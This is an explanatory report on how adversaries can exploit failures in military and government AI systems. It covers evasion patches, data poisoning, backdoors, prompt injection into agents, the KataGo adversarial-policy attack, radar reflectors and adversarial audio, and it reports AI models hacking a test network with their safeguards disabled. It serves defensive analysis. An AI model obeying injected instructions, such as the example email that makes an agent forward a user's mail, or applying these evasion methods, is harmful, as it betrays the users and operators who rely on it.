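# How adversaries can exploit failures in AI systems used by governments and militaries

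## Terms, attack types and where states use AI

Armed forces, intelligence services and other state bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in imagery, sort intercepted material, write software and answer staff questions. All of these systems make mistakes, and some of the mistakes follow patterns that an opponent can learn. Suppose an army uses software to find vehicles in drone pictures, and the software misses most of them when there is snow on the ground. If the army knows this, it may be able to compensate by having analysts check the snowy pictures themselves. But if an enemy finds out first, it can wait for snow before moving its vehicles. The flaw is then a vulnerability, even though nobody has tampered with the software.

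### From failure to vulnerability

A failure mode is a recognisable way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker. For example, a detector may miss vehicles in snow, or a chatbot may invent regulations. An exploitable failure is one that an adversary can cause, or wait for and use, with effort and expense that the gain justifies. If the detector fails only in a freezing fog that occurs twice a winter, an enemy commander who has to move this week gains little from knowing about it. If it also fails when a crew throws a white sheet over the truck, the commander can cause the failure easily and choose when to do so.

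Whether a failure is exploitable depends on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives two reasons why threat models for AI are unusually hard to write. The first is that many parties can cause trouble. For a military chatbot, they would include the company that supplies the model, the websites whose text it was trained on, the staff who use it, whoever wrote the documents that staff upload, and the outside systems it connects to. The second is that even a trained model's designers cannot reliably predict its behaviour. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas a trained model can go wrong on an input that closely resembles its training examples, and many models can give different answers when given the same prompt twice. Testers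 therefore learn little from a single attempt, so researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

AI safety means preventing harm from a system's own errors or misbehaviour. AI security means protecting a system's confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its data or copy the model), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot stop it working) against people who attack it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent and use an example to show how a defence against accidents can fail against an attacker. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum, which will almost certainly differ if noise has garbled the message. But Eve, an attacker, can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches.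 To stop her, Alice needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" this way. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats security as part of safety. Rescorla calls the division between malicious and non-malicious input conventional but somewhat blurry. The snow case is an example, since the flaw arises by accident but someone causes the loss deliberately. Lin and colleagues allow for this overlap. They describe safety flaws that become security risks, such as predictable biases or a model that is too trusting of its input, and security breaches that become safety failures, as when an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it. They also warn that fixing one flaw can open another, so a patched system needs testing again.

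### The US government's four terms

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gives American agencies official definitions of the qualities they are supposed to look for.

Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the conditions its builders intended. The vehicle detector that fails in snow is unreliable if the army ordered it for all seasons, but it may be reliable and still not robust if the army ordered it for a desert. An enemy who can shift the fighting to snowy mountains gains just as much in either case.

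The other two terms, steerability and controllability, concern the people in charge of a system. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives it has been given. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to intervene to correct it. An agency could have either without the other. A model may follow its objectives well but run too fast for anyone to stop it, or it may follow them poorly but have a reliable off switch. The White House also defines AI security, in terms close to those above, and "AI incident response", which covers both technical malfunctions and hostile attacks. Its list of definitions does not include AI safety.

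In November 2026 the US federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which can confuse readers of recent American documents. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports the change and notes that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). Its programmes continued under the new name.

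### Kinds of attack

Attackers can target the inputs a model receives in use, the model itself before deployment, or the computers it runs on. The military examples here are hypothetical.

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. An image-recognition model scores a picture for each category, such as "truck" or "background", using whatever patterns it learned in training. Some of these patterns mean nothing to people, and an attacker who finds them can disrupt them while leaving the object looking fairly ordinary. For example, a crew could paint a design on a truck's roof that lowers the "truck" score below the level at which the software alerts an analyst.

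Decoys produce the opposite error. The adversary sets out an object that the model misidentifies as a target, such as an inflatable missile launcher with a heater inside, and the other side fires a real missile at it or wastes an analyst's time on it. Decoys are much older than AI, and good ones fool people too. But if no person checks the image, a decoy only has to fool the software, which may take much less craftsmanship.

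Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. For example, a rival could post thousands of ship photographs with the wrong labels on the open web. An intelligence service that trained a ship classifier on photographs from the web might then end up with a model that confuses frigates with freighters.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a set trigger is present. An attacker can insert one by poisoning the training data, or by altering the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a finished model between the supplier and the customer. A detector with a backdoor could pass every acceptance test and then miss any vehicle with a certain symbol on its bonnet, because testers would notice the fault only if they happened to test that symbol.

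In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follows them. This works because the model takes in both its instructions and the document as text, with no dependable barrier between the two. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of a captured file that contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to leave out a particular brigade.

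The risks are greater with agents, AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. As Rescorla describes it, a piece of ordinary software called the wrapper passes the user's request to the model, along with a list of available tools. When the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Any tool that fetches outside material can therefore bring in text written by someone else, and that text can influence which tool runs next. Rescorla gives the example of an email that, when an agent summarises it, causes the agent to send the user's other emails to the attacker.

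Finally, an intruder can hack the computers that run the model instead. They could then steal the weights, lower the detector's sensitivity in a settings file, or shut the server down on the morning of an offensive. This requires no understanding of machine learning, and the defences are the same as for any other computer network.

Official catalogues use narrower categories. Kiribuchi and colleagues list eleven attack types, including model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times) and energy-latency attacks (inputs that make a model waste time and power). They find no counterpart for two of the eleven in the list kept by the US standards agency NIST. NIST sorts attacks by the kind of system and the attacker's aim, so model poisoning appears under three separate numbers. Counts of "known attacks" from different agencies are therefore not comparable. Decoys have no separate entry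 among the eleven, which cover civilian systems as much as military ones.

How much an attacker knows about a model often determines which attacks are possible. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such knowledge and can only try inputs and observe the results. Real adversaries often fall somewhere in between. An enemy who notices that columns moving in snow never draw fire can exploit this without knowing how the detector works. Someone designing a pattern for a truck roof to fool the detector would much rather have its weights, or a similar model to practise on.

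Defenders look for the same weaknesses in two main ways. Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to test it. Test and evaluation is the official process of checking a system before and after it is fielded, and it does not always include red-teaming.

### What states have put into service

The fullest public figures on AI use come from the Pentagon. Its main AI system for operations is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after its use in the Iran campaign (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight,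 ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Consolidation probably makes the work easier to run and defend, but it also means that one exploitable failure in Maven exposes many headquarters at once.

The Pentagon opened the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots for office work. Google's Gemini was the first available. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic's Claude is not included because the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. The chatbots on the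 portal are approved versions of products open to the public, so a foreign intelligence service can open an account and practise attacks on a similar system, though it is unclear how far the two versions differ.

Reported user numbers for GenAI.mil conflict. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count from the Pentagon's top AI officer. Both counts can be right only if the two officials were counting different things. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that 1.5 million people used AI "every day"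 (DefenseScoop, 2026), which looks much too high. By late May the portal had handled somewhat more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each since December (CDO Magazine, 2026, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*). At one prompt a day, 1.5 million people would send 57 million prompts in under six weeks, so half a million is the safer figure for regular users.

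What those users feed into the portal matters more to an attacker than how many users there are. GenAI.mil accepts uploaded files, uses them in its answers and can search the web, according to CDO Magazine, and each of these is a possible route for prompt injection. In the spring, the War Department said staff had built hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. (This is the administration's name for the Defense Department, which only Congress can officially rename.) Many of the agents may do simple tasks. Vincent, for example, mentions filling out travel forms as one use for the new ChatGPT tools.

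Coding agents, which write and run programs, deserve more attention than agents that fill in forms, because their tools may let them run any command on the user's computer. The Pentagon's totals do not list coding agents separately, so the number used for military software is not public.

The next step is deploying AI on classified networks. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to do this with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover two security grades, Impact Level 6 for information up to secret and Impact Level 7 for highly restricted data. An agreement does not put a model into service, and in September Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and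 top-secret networks as a future development. Cutting a model off from the public internet removes some routes of attack but leaves others, because intelligence agencies collect material that adversaries wrote, and some of it will reach the model.

Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. Israel's military has acknowledged a system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), that helps its analysts produce targets. Ukrainian forces fly drones with onboard vision that can stay on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so the recognition model has to work with no person watching. The White House asserts that America's rivals are fielding military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the public text gives no examples.

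## Theory: why a system that is right on average can still be exploited

Suppliers usually describe a recognition model by its average accuracy on a large set of test pictures, for example 99%. The model will be as accurate in the field only if the pictures there resemble the test pictures, with each kind appearing in roughly the same proportion. In a war, the enemy can partly control what those pictures contain.

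### Average and adversarial risk

Machine-learning researchers call a model's average error its risk, and write it like this:

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as a drone picture, and y is the correct answer for it, such as "truck". The model is f, and f(x) is its answer. The loss is a penalty for being wrong. In the simplest version, it is 1 when f(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. E is the expectation, the average over all the inputs the model might receive, with common kinds counting more than rare ones. With the simple penalty, the whole expression is the error rate.

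Adversarial risk adds an opponent:

E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

Here d is a change to the input, such as a stripe of paint on the truck's roof, and x + d is the picture after the change. The correct answer y stays the same, because a painted truck is still a truck. The threat model determines which changes are "allowed". For example, a crew can paint a roof but probably can't alter the satellite's camera. "Max" means that the opponent picks the most damaging allowed change for each picture, before the average is taken.

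Adversarial risk can't be lower than average risk, because leaving the picture alone is normally one of the allowed changes, but it can be much higher. Suppose a detector recognises 99 trucks out of 100, and the stripe fools it on 60 of those 99. The average risk is 1%. If the adversary can only add the stripe or leave the picture alone, the adversarial risk is 61%. Testing on unpainted trucks would not reveal this, however many were tested.

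The second formula covers evasion attacks but leaves out some other things an enemy can do. A commander who waits for snow changes which pictures the army gets, and therefore what E averages over, without altering any picture. Someone who poisons the training data changes f itself.

### Random misses and patterned misses

If a detector has a 1% chance of missing each of 10,000 vehicles, and each miss is independent of the others, about 100 vehicles will escape detection and neither side will know in advance which ones. The enemy can do very little with this, because the chance that all five trucks in a column go unseen is one in ten billion.

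Now suppose the detector misses every vehicle under a certain pattern of netting and detects all the others, and 100 of the 10,000 test vehicles happened to have that netting. The test score is 99% again, but an enemy who learns about the netting can hide as many vehicles as it has netting to cover. A tester can tell this detector from the first by checking what the missed vehicles have in common, but not by only counting misses, since both detectors miss the same number.

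Sending a second drone over the same ground helps with random misses, since it should find 99 of the 100 vehicles that the first one missed. It doesn't help with the netting if both drones run the same model. Human lookouts don't all have the same blind spots, but every copy of a trained model has the same weights, so a pattern that works against one copy works against all of them, on the same day and without further research.

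Real detectors fall between these two cases. Their misses tend to cluster, for example among small or half-covered vehicles, but even a good pattern will sometimes fail as the light and camera angle change. The opponent's advantage depends on how much of the error it can predict.

### When an exploit pays

An exploit is worth using when its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the value of the resources it requires. The attacker spends these resources mainly on finding the weakness, which happens once, and applying it, which happens in every attack.

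To see why the split matters, suppose that discovering the netting costs $1 million and hanging it on a truck costs $500. The netting raises a truck's chance of slipping past the detector from 1% to 81%, and each truck that slips past is worth $50,000 to the attacker. After the price of its netting, each truck then brings in an extra $39,500 on average, so the attacker recovers the $1 million with the 26th truck. The search isn't worth paying for to protect a single convoy of ten, but it clearly is if the same detector flies on every drone in the theatre. Each use also gives the defender a chance to notice the exploit and retrain the model, so an attacker may save a good exploit for an important day.

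The search is cheaper for an attacker who has the model, or a closely related one, and can try inputs in private. It is cheaper still if AI can do the searching. The best recent cost figures come from a neighbouring field, network intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest of these networks, which was built without a deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

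*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five-hour run must have been one of the faster ones, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

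The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The security firm Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra earlier in the autumn, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

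AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of finding an attack path through an enterprise network. Finding a roof pattern that fools a detector is a different problem, and none of these results measure attacks on recognition models. The AISI result bears directly on one route from the previous section, hacking the computer that runs the detector. It only hints at what is possible on the other routes, by showing that patient experimental work of a kind that used to need specialists can now cost a few hundred dollars.

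Defenders can use the same kind of search. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI trained to attack language models while several defending models train against it. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks, and the defenders' resistance to prompt injections from outside their training rose fairly steadily. When the researchers trained the attacker against defenders that did not learn, it became good at beating the model it had practised on but worse at beating others. So automated search helps an enemy who has a copy of the target more than one who has to practise on a substitute.

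### KataGo

The best-documented case of strong average performance hiding a simple weakness comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which ought to be good preparation for hostile opponents.

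*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could feed any board position to KataGo's network and see the output, but they didn't use its weights.

The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead), after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This was arguably a technicality, and the researchers blocked it with a hard-coded rule about when KataGo may pass. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played.

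They then trained another adversary, called the "cyclic" adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses about a move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

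The adversary is a bad Go player that human amateurs beat easily, although those amateurs would lose to KataGo. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

KataGo's developers began repairs in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from cyclic positions. The old adversary's win rate fell to almost nothing. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of the repaired program and tried two other defences. They ran nine rounds of alternating attack and repair, and they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The first two rows of the table show results from Wang and colleagues, and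 the rest show results from Tseng and colleagues. In each row, the researchers had trained or adjusted the adversary for that target.

| Target | Search steps per move | Games won by the cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
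| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had also improved, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean the repairs made KataGo worse. The repairs did make attacks harder. The December 2023 attack won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained with under 5% of the defended program's computing power won 81% of games at a low search setting and 4% at a higher one.

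No repair removed the weakness. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, but the defence did not extend to slightly different rings, which a human player would handle the same way. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then stop it from recovering. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks used 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so a defender who wants to get ahead of attackers has to do most of the search too.

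### Consistency on easy questions

Google researchers have measured something similar in language models, with no attacker involved. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave the questions to 18 models, several times each.

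On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers counted a family of variants as passed only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five models averaged 85.8%, so they failed about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the share of families passed at least once was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the share passed consistently.

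Random errors explain part of the drop, because a model that makes them 3% of the time will get at least one of four answers wrong about 11% of the time. An opponent can't exploit these errors, just as it can't exploit the die-rolling detector's. It can exploit errors more easily if it knows where they are concentrated. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. An opponent trying to fool a model that reads both pictures and text would therefore know to start with the pictures.

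The scores probably understate how well the models do on everyday questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrong.

### Why many patches are partial

When ordinary software has a security flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and check that the attack no longer works. A trained model has no faulty lines to correct, so engineers can instead retrain it on examples of the failure, as KataGo's developers did. This mostly changes its behaviour on inputs similar to those examples.

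In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) apply this point to generative AI, which produces text and images. They examine each part of such a system, from the training data through the layers of the network to the user interface, and identify 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. They come from the way models learn statistically, the contents of the data, and trade-offs in what training optimises, and they can persist from one version of a model to the next. The researchers conclude that many of these vulnerabilities can be only partly patched. They don't consider this unique to AI, since some older computer architectures also have weaknesses that nobody can fully remove.

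The RAND researchers judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unchecked material can plant a weakness that spreads to every system built on the model. An attacker can therefore do the work once, early on, and exploit the weakness many times. Some models also respond to trigger-like patterns that nobody planted, known as natural trojans. The main points of exposure are where outside text enters while the model is running: the user's prompt, the documents the system retrieves, and the context window, which is the text the model works from at a given moment. A model that summarises documents has to read them, so engineers can't close this opening without removing the function.

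Since patches won't remove every vulnerability, the report recommends tracking where data comes from, limiting what a system may do, and monitoring it for signs of attack. It also recommends testing with large numbers of varied attempts, because an exploit may work only some of the time. The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of real attacks, and it covers only generative models. Applying it to a vehicle detector is therefore an extrapolation, though I expect the point about patching to hold there too, given what happened with KataGo.

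### From a weakness to a usable attack

An enemy may not be able to find a weakness even if one exists. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo heavily from 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its flaw until they trained a program to look for it. The researchers had advantages that an army's opponent would often lack. They had their own copy of the target, they could query it as often as they liked, they saw at once whether an attack had worked, and the target stayed the same while they practised. An enemy facing a classified detector may have none of these advantages. It might see only that some trucks were hit and others weren't, and the defender might replace the model before the pattern became clear.

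The enemy must also be able to produce the input that triggers the failure. In Go, the adversary can place a stone on any legal point, and KataGo receives the exact position. Painting a roof to fool a drone gives the enemy less control, because the roof gets dusty and the drone may come in at a low angle or carry a heat sensor that the paint doesn't affect. RAND researchers who studied the feasibility of such attacks in 2022 judged that the attacks posed less risk to military systems than the academic literature implied.

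Reports of real attacks were also rare for a long time. *Position* (2024), a paper that proposes a standard way of recording AI security incidents, observed that they did not seem widespread. This is weak evidence about military AI today, because the observation is two years old and governments have reasons to keep successful attacks on their own systems secret.

A defender who relies on a weakness being hard to find also relies on nobody else finding it first. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1%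 and 3.5% of its games against two of those programs. Using a different model therefore gave some protection against an attack copied move for move, but much less against a person who understood the idea.

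## Experiments on image, radar and signal recognition

An opponent who wants to hide a truck from a recognition model can rarely test against that model. The usual method is to build or borrow a similar model, find a pattern that makes it fail, put the pattern on the truck and hope that the target model fails in the same way. Researchers have tested these steps many times on computers, but much less often with a real vehicle and an aircraft overhead.

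### How an evasion attack is made

The attacker starts with a stand-in model, called a surrogate, which might be a public detector with some extra training on aerial pictures. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error.

One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient once:

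x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

Here x, y, f and loss mean the same as in the risk formulas above, and x′ is the altered picture. ∇ₓ loss is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel (up or down), and ε is a small step. Each pixel changes slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. A single change barely matters, but thousands of them add up, and a person may not notice any difference.

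A truck crew can't adjust every pixel in an enemy's camera, so physical attacks generally use an adversarial patch. This is a printed or painted pattern that covers only one area but can look as strange as the attacker likes. The computer pastes a patch into many pictures, computes the gradient for the patch's pixels alone, adjusts them and repeats. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches for car roofs by minimising this sum for each picture:

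L(P) = max objectness + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

P is the patch. Objectness is the detector's confidence that a spot contains an object, and the attack lowers the highest objectness value in the picture. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth enough to print. The computer randomly rotates, resizes, brightens and darkens the patch so that the finished version doesn't depend on one camera angle or time of day.

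An attack transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker didn't use to design it. This happens fairly often because models trained on similar pictures often learn similar patterns. Designing the attack against several models at once makes transfer more likely. *GeoThreat* (2026) does this to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, when they interpret satellite and aerial images. Attacks transfer less reliably between different kinds of network. Changes computed against convolutional networks, the older standard in image recognition, often have little effect on detectors built on transformers.

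### What an attacker needs to know

The main public test of whether these attacks would work in war is still *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. In its scenario, a side called Blue is searching for a valuable object that belongs to Red. Blue has cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night) and equipment for intercepting signals. These collect more material than people can go through, so AI searches each feed and software combines the findings. People check only what the AI flags, so no one will look for Red's object if the AI misses it.

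The researchers assumed that Red can't alter the data inside Blue's network, because an intruder with that access could do more harm than changing pixels would. Red can only alter the object itself or the signals it sends.

They used digital changes to measure how much Red's knowledge matters. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as trucks, ships and dogs. It classified 73% of them correctly. They then attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method, varying what Red knew.

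| What Red knows about Blue's model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the model was close to useless in every row. Keeping everything secret raised Blue's accuracy by only ten percentage points. Blurring Red's training pictures, to imitate a side with different sensors, raised it only to 20%.

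Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images may be so uniform that any surrogate trained on them ends up very similar to Blue's model. A classified detector trained on unusual military imagery might be harder to imitate.

They also tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. Blue could split its data three ways, train a model on each part and keep two in reserve in case someone steals the one in use. But the smaller models were weaker, scoring 10% to 12% under the black-box attack. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective whatever Red knew, but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

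### Printed patches over the desert

Red did much worse outdoors. The researchers drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, the best case for Red. Digital versions of the patches cut detection to nearly zero.

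According to Zhang and colleagues, the printed patches confused the detectors at low heights, for example by making them mark one Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) appear to describe the same flights in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, but they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two groups may have used different standards, since marking a Jeep twice is a detector error but doesn't hide the Jeep.

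Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made an error. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches did set off false detections, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage worked too. They suspect the problem was scale. Even in a digital test, resizing the patch to 89.5% cancelled its effect, and the printed patches were much further from the right size. For a detector trained on satellite pictures at 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide represents something 48 metres across, but the researchers printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide. Most of the patches had also not been randomly resized during their design, though the researchers say that adding this step didn't help.

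The choice of attack also put Red at a disadvantage. Hartnett and colleagues used Robust DPatch, which makes a patch that attracts false detections and draws the detector away from other objects. They acknowledge that it wouldn't make sense to put such a patch on the vehicle you want to hide, but they did so because it let them film the patch against many backgrounds. Woo and Lee's method, which directly lowers the detector's confidence, is better suited to a roof.

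Robust DPatch also looks weak in tests published for Armory, a public test platform that came out of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, which covers simulated scenes viewed from above, Robust DPatch reduced a detector's mean average precision from 0.65 to 0.43, while another method, Adversarial Patch, reduced it to 0.05. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds, locates and correctly names objects. RAND ran Robust DPatch for up to 150,000 rounds, against at most 2,000 in the Armory tests, so RAND's patches may have been stronger than this comparison implies.

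Zhang and colleagues estimated from the flights that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate still wouldn't hide a vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the detector would catch the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to follow it.

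The second calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, and they probably aren't. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will usually fool it in the next, because the picture has barely changed. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a patch cut a single-object tracker's success rate from 54% to 16%. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the overall score of software that tracks several objects at once fell from 0.55 to 0.32, and nearly all of the loss came from failing to detect objects rather than mixing them up. Both tests were simulations with a sample of 20, so they don't prove that a real vehicle would escape, but they suggest that RAND's 3.3 seconds is optimistic for Blue.

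### Radar reflectors

Paint has little effect on radar, so an adversary has to change the echo instead. RAND looked at corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that bounce radar back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can return as much energy as a target of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects in the radar image.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, pasted into larger landscapes. When they simulated a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56.

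RAND concluded that reflectors are a poor choice for Red because the bright spots draw attention and Blue can retrain its model. Much larger reflectors, or transmitters that send false echoes, might hide an object, but they would also fool human analysts. RAND therefore judged that AI doesn't seem to add a weakness to radar that an enemy would exploit in the field. This depends on Blue finding out about the reflectors, because its model's score stays lower until it is retrained.

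The reflectors existed only on a computer, and later radar research has the same limit. *SAIPAS* (2025), which designs reflector attacks that should work from many directions, notes that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a radar recognition system.

### Disguised voices

In the signals test, Blue intercepts Red's voice messages and uses AI to transcribe them and identify the speaker. Red can't encrypt the messages, and its own listener has to understand them. The researchers recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and added noise computed with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient method for audio. A person heard no clear difference, but the software transcribed the phrase as "continue forward".

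They then compared this attack with cruder tricks, using a program that identifies speakers and clips of 100 people speaking Mandarin.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recording captures the sound. Lowering it by 10% seriously harmed identification, although a listener wouldn't notice the change. Blue could respond by training its model on recordings with many different sampling rates.

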